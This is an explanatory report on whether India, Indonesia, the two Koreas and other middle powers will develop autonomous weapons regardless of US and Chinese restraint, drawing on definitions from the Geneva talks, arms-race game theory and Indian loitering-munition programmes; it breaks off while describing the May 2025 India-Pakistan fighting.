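# Will India, Indonesia, the two Koreas and other middle powers build autonomous weapons whatever the United States and China do?

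## Which weapons and which states does the question concern?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without anyone approving each strike. Armed forces have used crude versions for generations, including mines, and warships have long carried automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer versions fly over an area and search for vehicles or radars to hit. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they extended their experts' talks by two years. Much of the worry concerns the United States and China, which have the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). But plenty of other states make drones and missiles, and many of them have enemies. These "middle powers" might build autonomous weapons even if both superpowers stopped. India, South Korea, North Korea and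 Indonesia are four quite different examples.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Many states share the understanding of "autonomous weapon" held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of object, such as the infrared signature of a certain armoured vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user has chosen a kind of target but does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

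A weapon can be autonomous without using AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It also counts the close-in guns on warships, the systems that protect tanks by shooting at incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead, wait over an area and destroy themselves by striking a target.

The definition excludes two related technologies, remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems. A remotely piloted drone may leave every decision about targets and force to its operator, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out. Decision-support systems are software that finds or ranks targets, or proposes actions, but leaves the decision to a person. Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the definition under discussion in Geneva would not cover these systems, although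 some participants think they raise much the same concerns as autonomous weapons.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on its own definition. As Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that the definition applies according to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also said that officers who send a weapon against a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but that if they name a category, such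 as tanks, and the weapon works out which objects in front of it belong to that category, the weapon is autonomous.

In the debate of 31 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland objected to that line and called the exception for pre-chosen targets a loophole. The longer a weapon flies and the further it travels, the more outdated the operator's judgement about the target becomes. South Korea asked for the opening sentence to mention lethal force or causing death, and the adopted text has a phrase to that effect. Sari raises the more awkward problem that, in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the part that finds the target and the part that fires may change from one engagement to the next, so it isn't always clear in advance which combination is "the weapon". A state could therefore acquire an autonomous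 weapon by connecting things it already owns.

### One munition, three arrangements

Soldiers and lawyers often sort weapons by a person's position in relation to the "loop" of finding and striking a target. For example, a unit might launch a loitering munition towards a valley where it expects an enemy radar truck. Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* quotes an older ICRC definition that splits the work into searching, detecting, identifying, tracking, selecting and attacking. Detecting, selecting and attacking are enough to tell the person's possible positions apart.

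With a person *in* the loop, the munition circles and sends video to an operator. Its software may detect a shape that resembles a radar truck and draw a box round it. The munition keeps circling until the operator decides that the shape is a radar truck and not a farmer's lorry, and presses a key.

With a person *on* the loop, the software detects the truck, selects it and starts a countdown of, say, fifteen seconds on the operator's screen. The operator can call off the attack. If she does nothing, because she agrees or because she is watching eleven other munitions, the attack goes ahead.

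When people are *out of* the loop, they make their last decision at launch. They load the target profile, set a search area and a time limit, and launch the munition. If it detects a radar signal that matches the profile, it dives at the source. The unit that launched it may learn what it struck only afterwards, if at all.

The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons with a person "in the loop" but includes those with a person "on the loop", who only supervises. *India and the Challenge of Autonomous Weapons* (Reddy, 2016) quotes the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which expressly includes weapons that their operators can override. According to the ICRC, people supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Israel's Harpy, which attacks air-defence radars, leaves people "out of the loop" once they have fired it. Reddy nevertheless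 called the Harpy "near-autonomous" and wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Ten years later, the ICRC describes the use of autonomous weapons in war as a reality. Part of the difference comes from advances in technology since 2016, and part from what each source counts as autonomous.

Real munitions can also shift from one arrangement to another. Suppose the operator picks the truck herself, and jamming then cuts the radio link for the last kilometre. If software keeps the munition pointed at that truck, it is providing terminal guidance. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already defined. But if the munition loses the truck behind some trees and its software looks for another object that matches, the munition is selecting a target. Jamming also changes the supervised case. An operator without a link cannot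 veto anything, so the munition is out of the loop unless its makers programmed it to abort. The airframe, camera and warhead may be identical in all these cases.

### What governments mean by human control

Human control is people's ability to limit what a weapon strikes, where and when, and to stop it. It comes in degrees, and the strictest is approval of each strike. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva expert group (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to secure it, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks; a means of switching the weapon off in time; and a ban on systems that significantly change their own mission settings without human involvement. A Harpy-like weapon with a small search area and a short flight time could meet much of that list.

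Some people think this allows too much. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. Several governments want more flexibility. Turkey told the September meeting that the agreed text should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, said that each state should decide its own forms and methods of control. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement in the same text, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A defence ministry's promise to keep humans in control therefore means little until the ministry specifies whether an officer will approve every strike or only mark the search area on a map.

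### Why outsiders seldom know

A video of a drone hitting a tank looks the same whether a pilot steered the drone, a pilot chose the tank and software did the steering, or software did both. The wreckage does not help much either, because the difference lies in a software setting. To find out, an investigator would want the mission log, the target profile and a record of the radio link, all of which armed forces have good reasons to keep secret. Anews says, more cautiously, that public information does not always establish how far people took part in an individual attack.

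That is a reason to read claims of use cautiously. In November 2026 an Amnesty International official said, in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), that reports of testing, integration and deployment were growing. Such reports are good evidence that armed forces are interested and that companies have something to sell, but weaker evidence about who, or what, chose a given target. A manufacturer gains from overstating how much its product can do alone, and a government under criticism gains from emphasizing that an officer signed off.

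Official announcements of "AI-enabled" weapons need the same care. The AI may stabilise a camera, plan a route round bad weather, keep a drone flying when satellite navigation fails, or highlight objects for an operator to judge. None of these functions makes a weapon autonomous, and a weapon can be autonomous without AI, so the label is weak evidence of autonomy. Better evidence would be a specification or test report describing what the weapon does after launch without further commands, and against which kinds of object.

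The Geneva test of capability makes it easier to establish that a state has *built* an autonomous weapon, because one needs to show only that the weapon can select and attack targets by itself. Tenders, demonstrations and sales brochures can provide evidence of this. Showing that a state has *used* the weapon that way requires knowing what happened on the day, and evidence of that is rare.

### Four middle powers, if that is what they are

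A middle power here means a state with substantial military or industrial strength that is not a superpower. Scholars have never agreed on a definition. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that definitions usually draw on material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how a state describes itself. These criteria give different answers for the same country. India has nuclear weapons and the world's largest population, and many Indians would say "middle" ranks it too low. North Korea also has nuclear weapons, but it has a small economy and hardly any of the diplomatic habits the term suggests. South Korea and Indonesia fit the term better.

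Writers on AI policy use "middle power" in a narrower sense. Schwab and colleagues define an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most advanced general-purpose models but still influences how people use and regulate them. This definition suits the regulation of chatbots better than it suits weapons. A munition that recognises a radar signal does not need a frontier model, so a state that is far behind in AI generally can still make such a munition.

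The four states differ in ways that should affect the answer. India faces two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, across disputed land borders. Reddy based the case for Indian autonomous weapons on those threats, on rugged terrain that is costly to patrol with soldiers, and on the domestic arms industry and its exports. South Korea is wealthy, makes advanced weapons (including a sentry gun with an automatic mode), and depends on an alliance with the United States. Across the border, by contrast, North Korea is under UN sanctions that restrict what it can buy, and the United States has little left to threaten it with short of war. Indonesia is non-aligned, and no rival threatens it as urgently.

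Indonesia is in some ways the most informative of the four because it has no dangerous neighbour. If only the other three build autonomous weapons, fear of a neighbour is enough to explain why. If Indonesia builds them too, then prestige, industry, the policing of a vast archipelago or imitation must be part of the reason. Four countries are too few to estimate what share of middle powers will build these weapons. Adding Turkey, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Ukraine would probably make the group look keener on them.

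### The claim, in two parts

This report tests the claim that these states will build autonomous weapons, and the further claim that they will do so whatever the United States and China do. People often make the two claims together, but they need different evidence.

The first part of the question is a forecast, and present programmes bear on it directly. If mines and ships' close-in guns count as autonomous weapons, the forecast is true by definition, because almost every navy already has them. It is worth debating only for mobile weapons that search an area and choose among the objects they find there, especially vehicles and people. The ICRC observes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and that these constraints have begun to loosen. A middle power that builds mobile weapons of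 this kind helps to loosen them.

The second part is a counterfactual. The United States and China have not held back, so nobody can observe what India or Indonesia would do if those two countries did. A new Indian munition is evidence that India builds under present conditions, but it would be just as likely to appear if India were only responding to China. Assessing the second part therefore requires looking at what each programme is for, who supplies its parts, what pressure an ally could apply, and what comparable states did when great powers gave up other weapons. The answer could also differ by country. Chinese restraint might remove one of India's reasons to build and leave the other, Pakistan, while North Korea's reasons mostly concern South Korea and the United States.

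Building a weapon is also distinct from buying or deploying one. A state builds a weapon when its own laboratories and firms design and produce it. If it buys one instead, the seller's restraint matters a great deal, and a ban on exports could achieve what a ban on development could not. Deployment, meaning issuing the weapon to units that may use it in its autonomous mode, is a separate decision. The Rolling text of December 2025 reflects these differences, with one provision on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and others on use. A government might fund a prototype and never order it. It might also field thousands of munitions with a person approving every strike, and keep the autonomous mode for a war in which jamming leaves it no other way to use them.

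## Why would a state build because it expects others to?

A government may prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still build them because it doubts that its rivals will go without them. If that doubt explains a programme, restraint by other states could remove the reason for it, but such restraint would matter much less to a programme that exists to win exports or prestige. Political scientists and economists developed this argument about doubt with battleships and nuclear missiles in mind. Their models help show how much trust a state would need before it held back, and which states it would have to trust.

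### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the argument its best-known form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He observed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Governments have few protective measures as harmless to others as bars on a householder's windows. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

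Loitering munitions raise the same difficulty. A state might stock them to destroy an invader's radars, but they would work just as well in a surprise attack. Its neighbours cannot see which use it has in mind, and they cannot easily see whether an officer approves each strike, so a cautious neighbour will plan for the worse possibility.

Leaders who do not understand the dilemma make it worse. If they are sure that everyone knows their own weapons are defensive, they will take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Jervis quoted a 1949 Senate hearing at which the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only an aggressor could have cause to fear the new NATO treaty. He also described the opposite mistake, made by British leaders in the 1930s, who treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure. Leaders may be unable to tell for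 years whether a rival is frightened or predatory.

### Two games

In 1903 a British officer wrote a memorandum on whether to extend a railway from Quetta towards the Persian border to help defend India. He considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and he concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis pointed out, the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and this omission strongly biased the analysis.

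Suppose a state compares all four possible outcomes by scoring them. The numbers here are invented and matter only relative to one another. Mutual restraint scores 4, mutual building scores 2, and holding back while the rival builds scores 0. The score for building alone determines which of two well-known games the states are playing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
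| State builds, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| State builds, assurance game | 3 | 2 |

When building alone is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by building whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 4) or builds (2 instead of 0). Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. More trust would not help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still build to get 5. For both to hold back, something has to change the scores, such as a penalty for building or the prospect of losing valuable cooperation later. Jervis noted that if the same states expect to play repeatedly with no known end, each may be willing to give up the chance to cheat provided the others do too.

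When building alone is worth only 3, the game is an assurance game. Jervis called it the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they stay at their posts, but who may each run after a rabbit for fear that somebody else will. A state now does better to hold back if its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) and to build if its rival builds (2 rather than 0).

A state does not know what its rival will do, so let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Holding back then has an expected score of 4*p*. Building has an expected score of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The state should hold back only if

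4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

The right-hand side simplifies to *p* + 2, so the condition becomes 3*p* ≥ 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. Holding back earns the state one point more than building if its rival also holds back (4 instead of 3), but two points less if the rival builds (0 instead of 2), so the odds that the rival will hold back must be at least two to one. A government that sees a 60% chance of its rival holding back should still build. If both governments think that way, both will build, although each would have preferred that neither did.

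Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. The threshold changes with the scores. If holding back while the rival builds scored 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 50%, and if it scored −4, the threshold would rise to about 86%.

Autonomy might raise or lower this score. A state that already has remotely piloted munitions may be able to add an autonomous mode within months, so a rival's head start would do limited harm. But the rival could add one just as quickly and quietly, so the state would have less reason to trust its restraint. A state without such munitions, or without realistic test data, would take longer to catch up and have more to fear from waiting.

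Governments also get *p* wrong. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The United States was spending 0.4% of its gross domestic product on the project in 1944. Without the American sprint, according to the same article, Soviet spies would have had no such secrets to steal, and the Soviet bomb would have come later. The Americans underestimated German restraint, or German incapacity, which has the same effect on *p*. The bomb they built in response gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own and secrets that helped it do so sooner.

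### More than one rival

Few states have only one rival. Jervis argued that how threatened a state feels depends partly on how many enemies it thinks it must be ready to fight. He quoted Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, complaining that small states were buying large warships that might one day join Britain's enemies: "It is sport to them. It is death to us." Churchill was worried about what are now called middle powers.

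Suppose a state will hold back only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will too, and suppose each rival decides independently. The chance that they all hold back is then the product of the separate chances. With two rivals, the state must think each is about 82% likely to hold back. With three the figure is 87%, and with five it is 92%. A state that thought each of five rivals was 90% likely to hold back would put the chance that all five do at only 59%, and would build.

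India has at least two such rivals, China and Pakistan. If Indian leaders put the chance of restraint at 50% for each, the chance that both hold back is 25%. (These numbers are again invented, since nobody outside the Indian government knows its leaders' real estimates.) If China then renounces autonomous weapons so convincingly that Indian leaders treat its restraint as certain, the joint chance rises to 50%. That is still below the 67% that India needs, so India builds anyway. American restraint matters only if India counts the United States as a rival or expects its example to influence the other two.

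The multiplication exaggerates some things, but part of the result does not depend on it. The chance that all rivals hold back can never be higher than the chance that the least trusted one does. If the state thinks a rival other than the superpower is less than two-thirds likely to hold back, the superpower's promise cannot be enough unless it also makes that rival more likely to hold back.

The assumption of independence matters most for that last condition. In the example, Indian leaders learned nothing about Pakistan's decision from China's, which is hard to believe. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. If a Chinese renunciation also meant that China stopped supplying parts, or pressed Pakistan to follow, Indian leaders might raise their estimate of Pakistani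 restraint from 50% to 80%. The joint chance would then be 80%, and India would hold back. Pakistan might also feel abandoned and build more. So whether a Chinese renunciation reverses India's choice could depend on how it affects Pakistan, which the simple model leaves out.

Links of this kind can make restraint more or less likely. If five rivals were certain to act alike, perhaps because they had all joined one well-policed treaty, a state would need only 67% confidence that they would hold back, the same as for a single rival. But a war in which autonomous weapons proved decisive would persuade all five to build at once.

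Another assumption is that one armed rival is as bad as several. Indian leaders might mind Pakistani autonomous weapons much less if China had none. If India scores 1 for holding back while only Pakistan builds, the threshold falls to 50%, exactly the probability India assigns to Pakistan holding back. Chinese restraint would then be just enough for India to hold back too.

The games also reduce a programme of several years to one simultaneous, all-or-nothing choice, whereas in practice states can move in stages and watch each other. Jervis recommended breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can check the other's behaviour before it risks much. He also thought inspection could help where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. Neither remedy suits autonomous weapons very well, because inspectors can count launchers but the decisive feature may be in the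 code. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue similarly in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the advanced AI over which the United States and China are competing is harder to count than planes or missiles.

### How a small doubt can spread

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found that a two-thirds threshold can be impossible to meet even when neither side wants the weapons. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) models two governments that decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each scores zero. A government that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. Building has a cost *c*, and building alone brings a gain *μ*, so a lone builder scores *μ* − *c*. If both build, each scores −*c*.

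Each government knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. This cost includes moral reluctance and the other uses a leader has for the money, minus any private benefit such as prestige or the gratitude of an important constituency. A government whose cost is below *μ* will build whatever its rival does. All the others prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but because *d* is larger than any possible cost, they will also build if they are sure their rival will.

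The reasoning starts with the few governments that would build whatever they expected others to do. Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.4, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 5% of possible governments have a cost below 0.4 and will build in any case. A government that sees a 5% risk of facing one of them does better to build if its own cost is below 0.88, and 11% of possible governments have costs that low. The risk of facing a builder is therefore 11%, which makes building the better choice for any government with a cost below about 1.46. Repeating the calculation raises the share of builders to 18%, then 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and the next step includes everyone. All of these steps take place in the governments' reasoning, so two governments that would both rather not build, and probably know this about each other, can still decide to build without any provocation.

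Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this unravelling the multiplier condition. It holds if, for a government with any possible cost of building *c*, the chance of meeting a government at least as willing to build, multiplied by the loss *d* from being unarmed against it, is at least *c*. In symbols, *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less. When the condition holds, any positive share of governments that build regardless, however tiny, makes mutual building the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone).

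The spiral can stop early if few governments have low costs, so that the share with a cost below *c* is (*c*/8)². Even if *μ* rises until 5% of governments again build regardless of what others do, the share of builders levels off at about 12%. So the outcome depends less on how many governments build regardless than on how many are only slightly reluctant. For autonomous weapons that second group may be large, since the hardware is relatively cheap and many armed forces already own most of it.

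The spiral also requires each government to be uncertain about the other's preferences. If one government's preferences were public and clearly peaceful, both could hold back, unless its rival was one of the few that build regardless. A single state could therefore do a lot of good by proving its reluctance to build, even if its rival stayed secretive, but that reluctance is hard to prove.

### When talk can help

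Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which governments learn something from each other's free, unenforceable talk, even though each has a reason to sound peaceful so that its rival will disarm. Each government announces itself a "Dove" or a "Hawk" before deciding whether to build weapons. Governments with the highest costs of building, which are the most peaceful, say "Dove". So do those with the lowest costs, because they want to exploit a trusting rival. Those with costs a little above the lowest say "Hawk", because they most want to do the same as the rival and this message removes their uncertainty about what the rival will do.

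When two Hawks meet, both hold back, because each has revealed that it is not the type that builds regardless. When a Hawk meets a Dove, both build. When two Doves meet, the peaceful ones hold back, but impostors, who would build regardless, do so. A peaceful government accepts the risk of facing an impostor as long as impostors are rare, and as they become rarer, the chance that anyone builds falls towards zero. Without talk, both states were certain to build when the multiplier condition held.

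The result holds only if aggressive governments are rare, and it does not protect a peaceful government that meets one. It also does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where everybody is known to prefer building. The paper's historical examples are mixed. Churchill proposed a pause in battleship construction for 1913, and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, but he did not intend to keep the agreement. Both sides may have been sincere Doves when they signed the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

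The talks in Geneva give states many chances to call themselves Doves. Both sincere and insincere governments would say that people will stay in control of weapons, so a delegate's statement to that effect should only slightly change a rival's estimate of whether the state is a Dove. An action that an insincere government would be less willing to take, such as opening a test range to visitors, would be better evidence.

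Fear of a rival's weapons sometimes makes a state less willing to build its own, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. If both states building were the worst outcome for each, worse even than being the only one to hold back, they would be playing the game of Chicken, in which a side that expects the other to stand firm gives way. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found in a model of bargaining and conflict that one side's toughness makes the other tougher when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and makes it less tough otherwise. Cheap drones that strike quickly seem closer to the first case, though a small state whose rival could outbuild it many times over may be closer to the second.

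### Arming that no rival causes

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, separated the reasons that come from rivals from those that do not. He began the work while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War and published it in 1919, according to Smith, who has written about Richardson's influence. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two states, the equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

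d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The left-hand sides are how fast the two states are arming. A state arms faster the more weapons its rival has (*ky*) and slower the more its own weapons already cost it (*αx*). The last term, *g* or *h*, does not depend on either state's weapons. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson describing these terms as "grievances and ambitions, provisionally regarded as constant".

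If the two states are alike and react to each other more strongly than they tire of the expense (*k* greater than *α*), their armaments grow without limit once they start to grow. If fatigue is stronger, each state's armaments settle at *g*/(*α* − *k*). With *k* = 0.5, *α* = 1 and *g* = 10, that level is 20. If one state then disarms completely and stays disarmed, the other settles at *g*/*α*, which is 10, so it keeps the half of its weapons that were not a response to its rival.

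For a middle power, *g* would include national motives that do not depend on rivals, such as industry or status. A state with a large *g* might order fewer weapons if the superpowers held back, but it would not stop. In the game with scores, the same motives would raise the value of building enough to make it the better choice at any *p*.

The constant may partly reflect rivalry, though. *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race*, a paper in India's Defence Science Journal, models each state's grievance as a delayed response to the other's armaments. If the delay is very long, grievance looks constant even though the rival's past weapons caused it. Grievances from old wars in South Asia or Korea could work this way. A rival's restraint would then eventually reduce a state's desire to arm, but perhaps not for decades.

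Richardson's equations are better for separating a state's reasons for arming than for forecasting. Estimating *g* for India or Indonesia would require years of data on autonomous weapons spending alone, and a way to tell spending prompted by a rival from spending that merely happened at the same time.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the present competition in AI is not an arms race, although many people call it one. He uses a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, which requires two or more states of roughly comparable strength to increase their military spending abnormally fast, at the same time, and because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation,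 and arms-race growth at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%.

Military AI fell far short of that. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the United States spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. CEPA, a Washington think tank, has published a blunter version of the complaint, which attributes the phrase to intellectual laziness and says that politicians mostly use it to press for money or attack their opponents.

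The point about electricity is a good argument against the phrase "AI arms race", but it does not apply to autonomous weapons, because a munition that hunts for radars is clearly a weapon. Wallace's threshold is only one of several. Scharre acknowledged that some scholars use other numbers or none, and that rapid growth in forces, rather than budgets, can count. Kempkey and colleagues write that arms-race dynamics are already observable, citing an exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and the spread of AI capabilities tested in battle. This is evidence that the technology is spreading, which can happen without the reciprocal increases that Wallace required.

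Scharre had not changed his mind by December 2025, when he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He preferred to call it an adoption competition. He again relied on a Bloomberg count, then a couple of years old, that put AI at about 1% of the American defence budget. The count does not cover American spending in 2025 or 2026, or any spending by the four middle powers, so his verdict on those years is weaker than it sounds.

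Total military spending in 2025 and 2026, however fast it grew, cannot confirm or rule out a race in autonomous weapons either, because Wallace's test suits battleships better than cheap munitions. Doubling American spending on AI in 2020 would have added only 0.7% to the defence budget. To raise the whole budget by 10% on its own, AI spending would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a year. Two states could fill their arsenals with autonomous drones, each because of the other, without crossing Wallace's line, or they could both cross it by buying fighter jets and shells.

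Scharre does not dispute the mechanism, but he thinks "security dilemma" describes it better. He accepts that states could get into what he calls an "arms race in speed", in which each automates more decisions to match the other's reaction times. He also warns governments against announcing an arms race, because a state that believes one is under way may cut short its testing to field a weapon first. In the assurance game, such announcements lower every state's *p*.

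A history of two particular rivals' programmes would be better evidence than a budget total. It would show whether one side's tests and purchases follow the other's, whether its officials give the rival's weapons as the reason, and whether its programme slows when the rival's does. A programme that began before the rival had anything comparable, or that continues after the rival stops, probably reflects Richardson's constant more than the rival's weapons.

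## What is India building, and against whom?

India's armed forces already own Israeli munitions that can find and attack radars without a person approving each strike, and they probably fired some at Pakistan in May 2025. Indian companies are now developing weapons that would fly much further and, according to their makers, operate more autonomously, but the armed forces have not yet ordered the most ambitious ones. Most of India's other military AI monitors borders, combines radar feeds or suggests targets.

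### Software that watches and advises

The army's "silent sentry" is a grey, 3D-printed robot with one large eye that slides along a rail. *The future in the present* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) reports that soldiers can control it remotely or let it run by itself within set limits. Its role is limited to detecting people and recognising faces. The army can install it on fences along the border with Pakistan, though it is unclear how many fences have one. Financial Express reports that many army units also use Israeli SMASH rifle sights, whose software tracks a target for the soldier holding the rifle.

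By May 2025, the army was using about 23 applications for finding targets at longer range. One collates electronic intelligence and tracks enemy sensors by frequency and signature, including which unit each belongs to and where it has moved. Another forecasts the weather deep inside enemy territory so that gunners can correct their aim. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the conflict, described these tools in Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). He said that a human stayed in the loop throughout, which would make them decision-support systems. A newer tool, Sama Drishti, lets commanders query operational and intelligence data in ordinary language.

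Akashteer is harder to classify. It is a vehicle-mounted network that combines data from several kinds of army radar into one picture of the sky and shares it with control rooms and gun crews. It also connects to the air force's and navy's networks. Bharat Electronics makes it under a contract worth 19.82 billion rupees (about $240 million), according to The Hitavada's *BEL's Akashteer proves its mettle*. The army has fielded it and used it in combat.

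It is less clear how much Akashteer decides. The government promises "automated, real-time engagement decisions" in the Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*. That could mean that the software matches an incoming drone to the best-placed gun and the crew decides whether to fire. It could also mean that the gun fires unless somebody objects, which would make the whole network an autonomous weapon, much like the automatic guns on warships.

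### Munitions that search

In 2009, the air force signed a $100 million contract for Israel's Harop, a newer relative of the radar-hunting Harpy. Financial Express' *How Rs 158 crore Nagastra deal gives boost* traces India's loitering munitions from that purchase to the Nagastra-1, the first made in India, of which the army ordered 480. The army has since received 450 of a later version, the Nagastra-1R, for Rs 158 crore, or roughly $42,000 each.

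The Nagastra-1 weighs 9 kg and can stay in the air for half an hour. It has a range of 15 km with a person in the loop and 30 km in "autonomous mode", probably because the munition flies beyond the reach of its radio link to coordinates using satellite navigation. The published figures don't show whether it then strikes the spot a soldier picked or looks for its own target.

In July 2026 the army asked industry for a far larger weapon, a loitering munition with a range of 1,000 km. Indian Defense News' *Indian Army Pursues Indigenous AI-Enabled 1,000 Km Long Range Loiter Munition* (2026) lists the other requirements: a speed of at least 400 km/h, a 25 kg warhead with a kill radius of 50 metres, AI-enabled targeting, and the ability to work where satellite navigation fails. Each system would include fifteen munitions, a launch vehicle, a ground control station and a simulator. The army has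 not fixed the size of the order. Under Make-II, the procurement route it chose, companies pay for development and the army commits to buying only if the result meets the specification.

This weapon exists only as a request, and the reported requirements do not specify whether a person must approve the strike. The other requirements hint that it may have to strike without that approval. At 400 km/h, a flight of 1,000 km takes two and a half hours, and a mobile missile launcher, unlike an airfield, may move in that time. To hit it, the munition would need either a working link to an operator or software that can search for the launcher. An enemy able to jam satellite navigation over the target will probably try to jam the link as well.

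Indian companies have several candidates at different stages:

- NewSpace Research and Technologies has flown the Sheshnaag-150, which it showed at a Riyadh arms fair in early 2026. The company advertises swarms whose members share data, take on new tasks in flight and reorganise when some are lost. Indian Defense News' *India Unveils 1,000 km Sheshnaag 150 Swarm Drone For Deep Strike Missions* (2026) found no confirmed buyer.
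- Solar and the state-run National Aerospace Laboratories have agreed to develop a munition with a 900 km range. Zee News' *India Unleashes 900 KM Death Drone*, whose tone matches its title, reports that it will identify targets by itself and let an operator take control until the final moment. If it attacks unless the operator steps in, that is a supervised autonomous weapon.
- IG Defence tested a 1,000 km drone called KAL in late 2026. It can navigate by comparing what its cameras see as it moves. The company has not disclosed how much of a mission KAL carries out by itself, as Rout, in *India's longest 1,000 km range strike drone tested with advanced tech*, points out.

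The Sheshnaag and the Solar munition look too slow for the army's request. The Sheshnaag's advertised range and endurance imply an average speed of about 200 km/h, and the Solar munition's imply 150 km/h at most. The army has separately shortlisted Tata Advanced Systems and NIBE Defence to supply 850 attack drones with ranges above 100 km, and that purchase is much closer to delivery than any swarm.

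### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The fighting that followed lasted from 7 to 10 May and probably killed fewer than 200 people, more than 50 of them in firing near the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. It was the first time the two countries had both used drones to damage each other, according to *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

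India began its attack on 7 May by striking nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. It hit the distant sites with cruise missiles and glide bombs. According to Layton's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, it hit those near the border with guided artillery and drones, reportedly Israeli-designed SkyStriker loitering munitions. India had not attacked Pakistan's air defences first, and it lost aircraft. Pakistan claimed six, the Stimson Center found substantiating evidence for up to four, and Ladwig's *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026) puts the figure at two or more.

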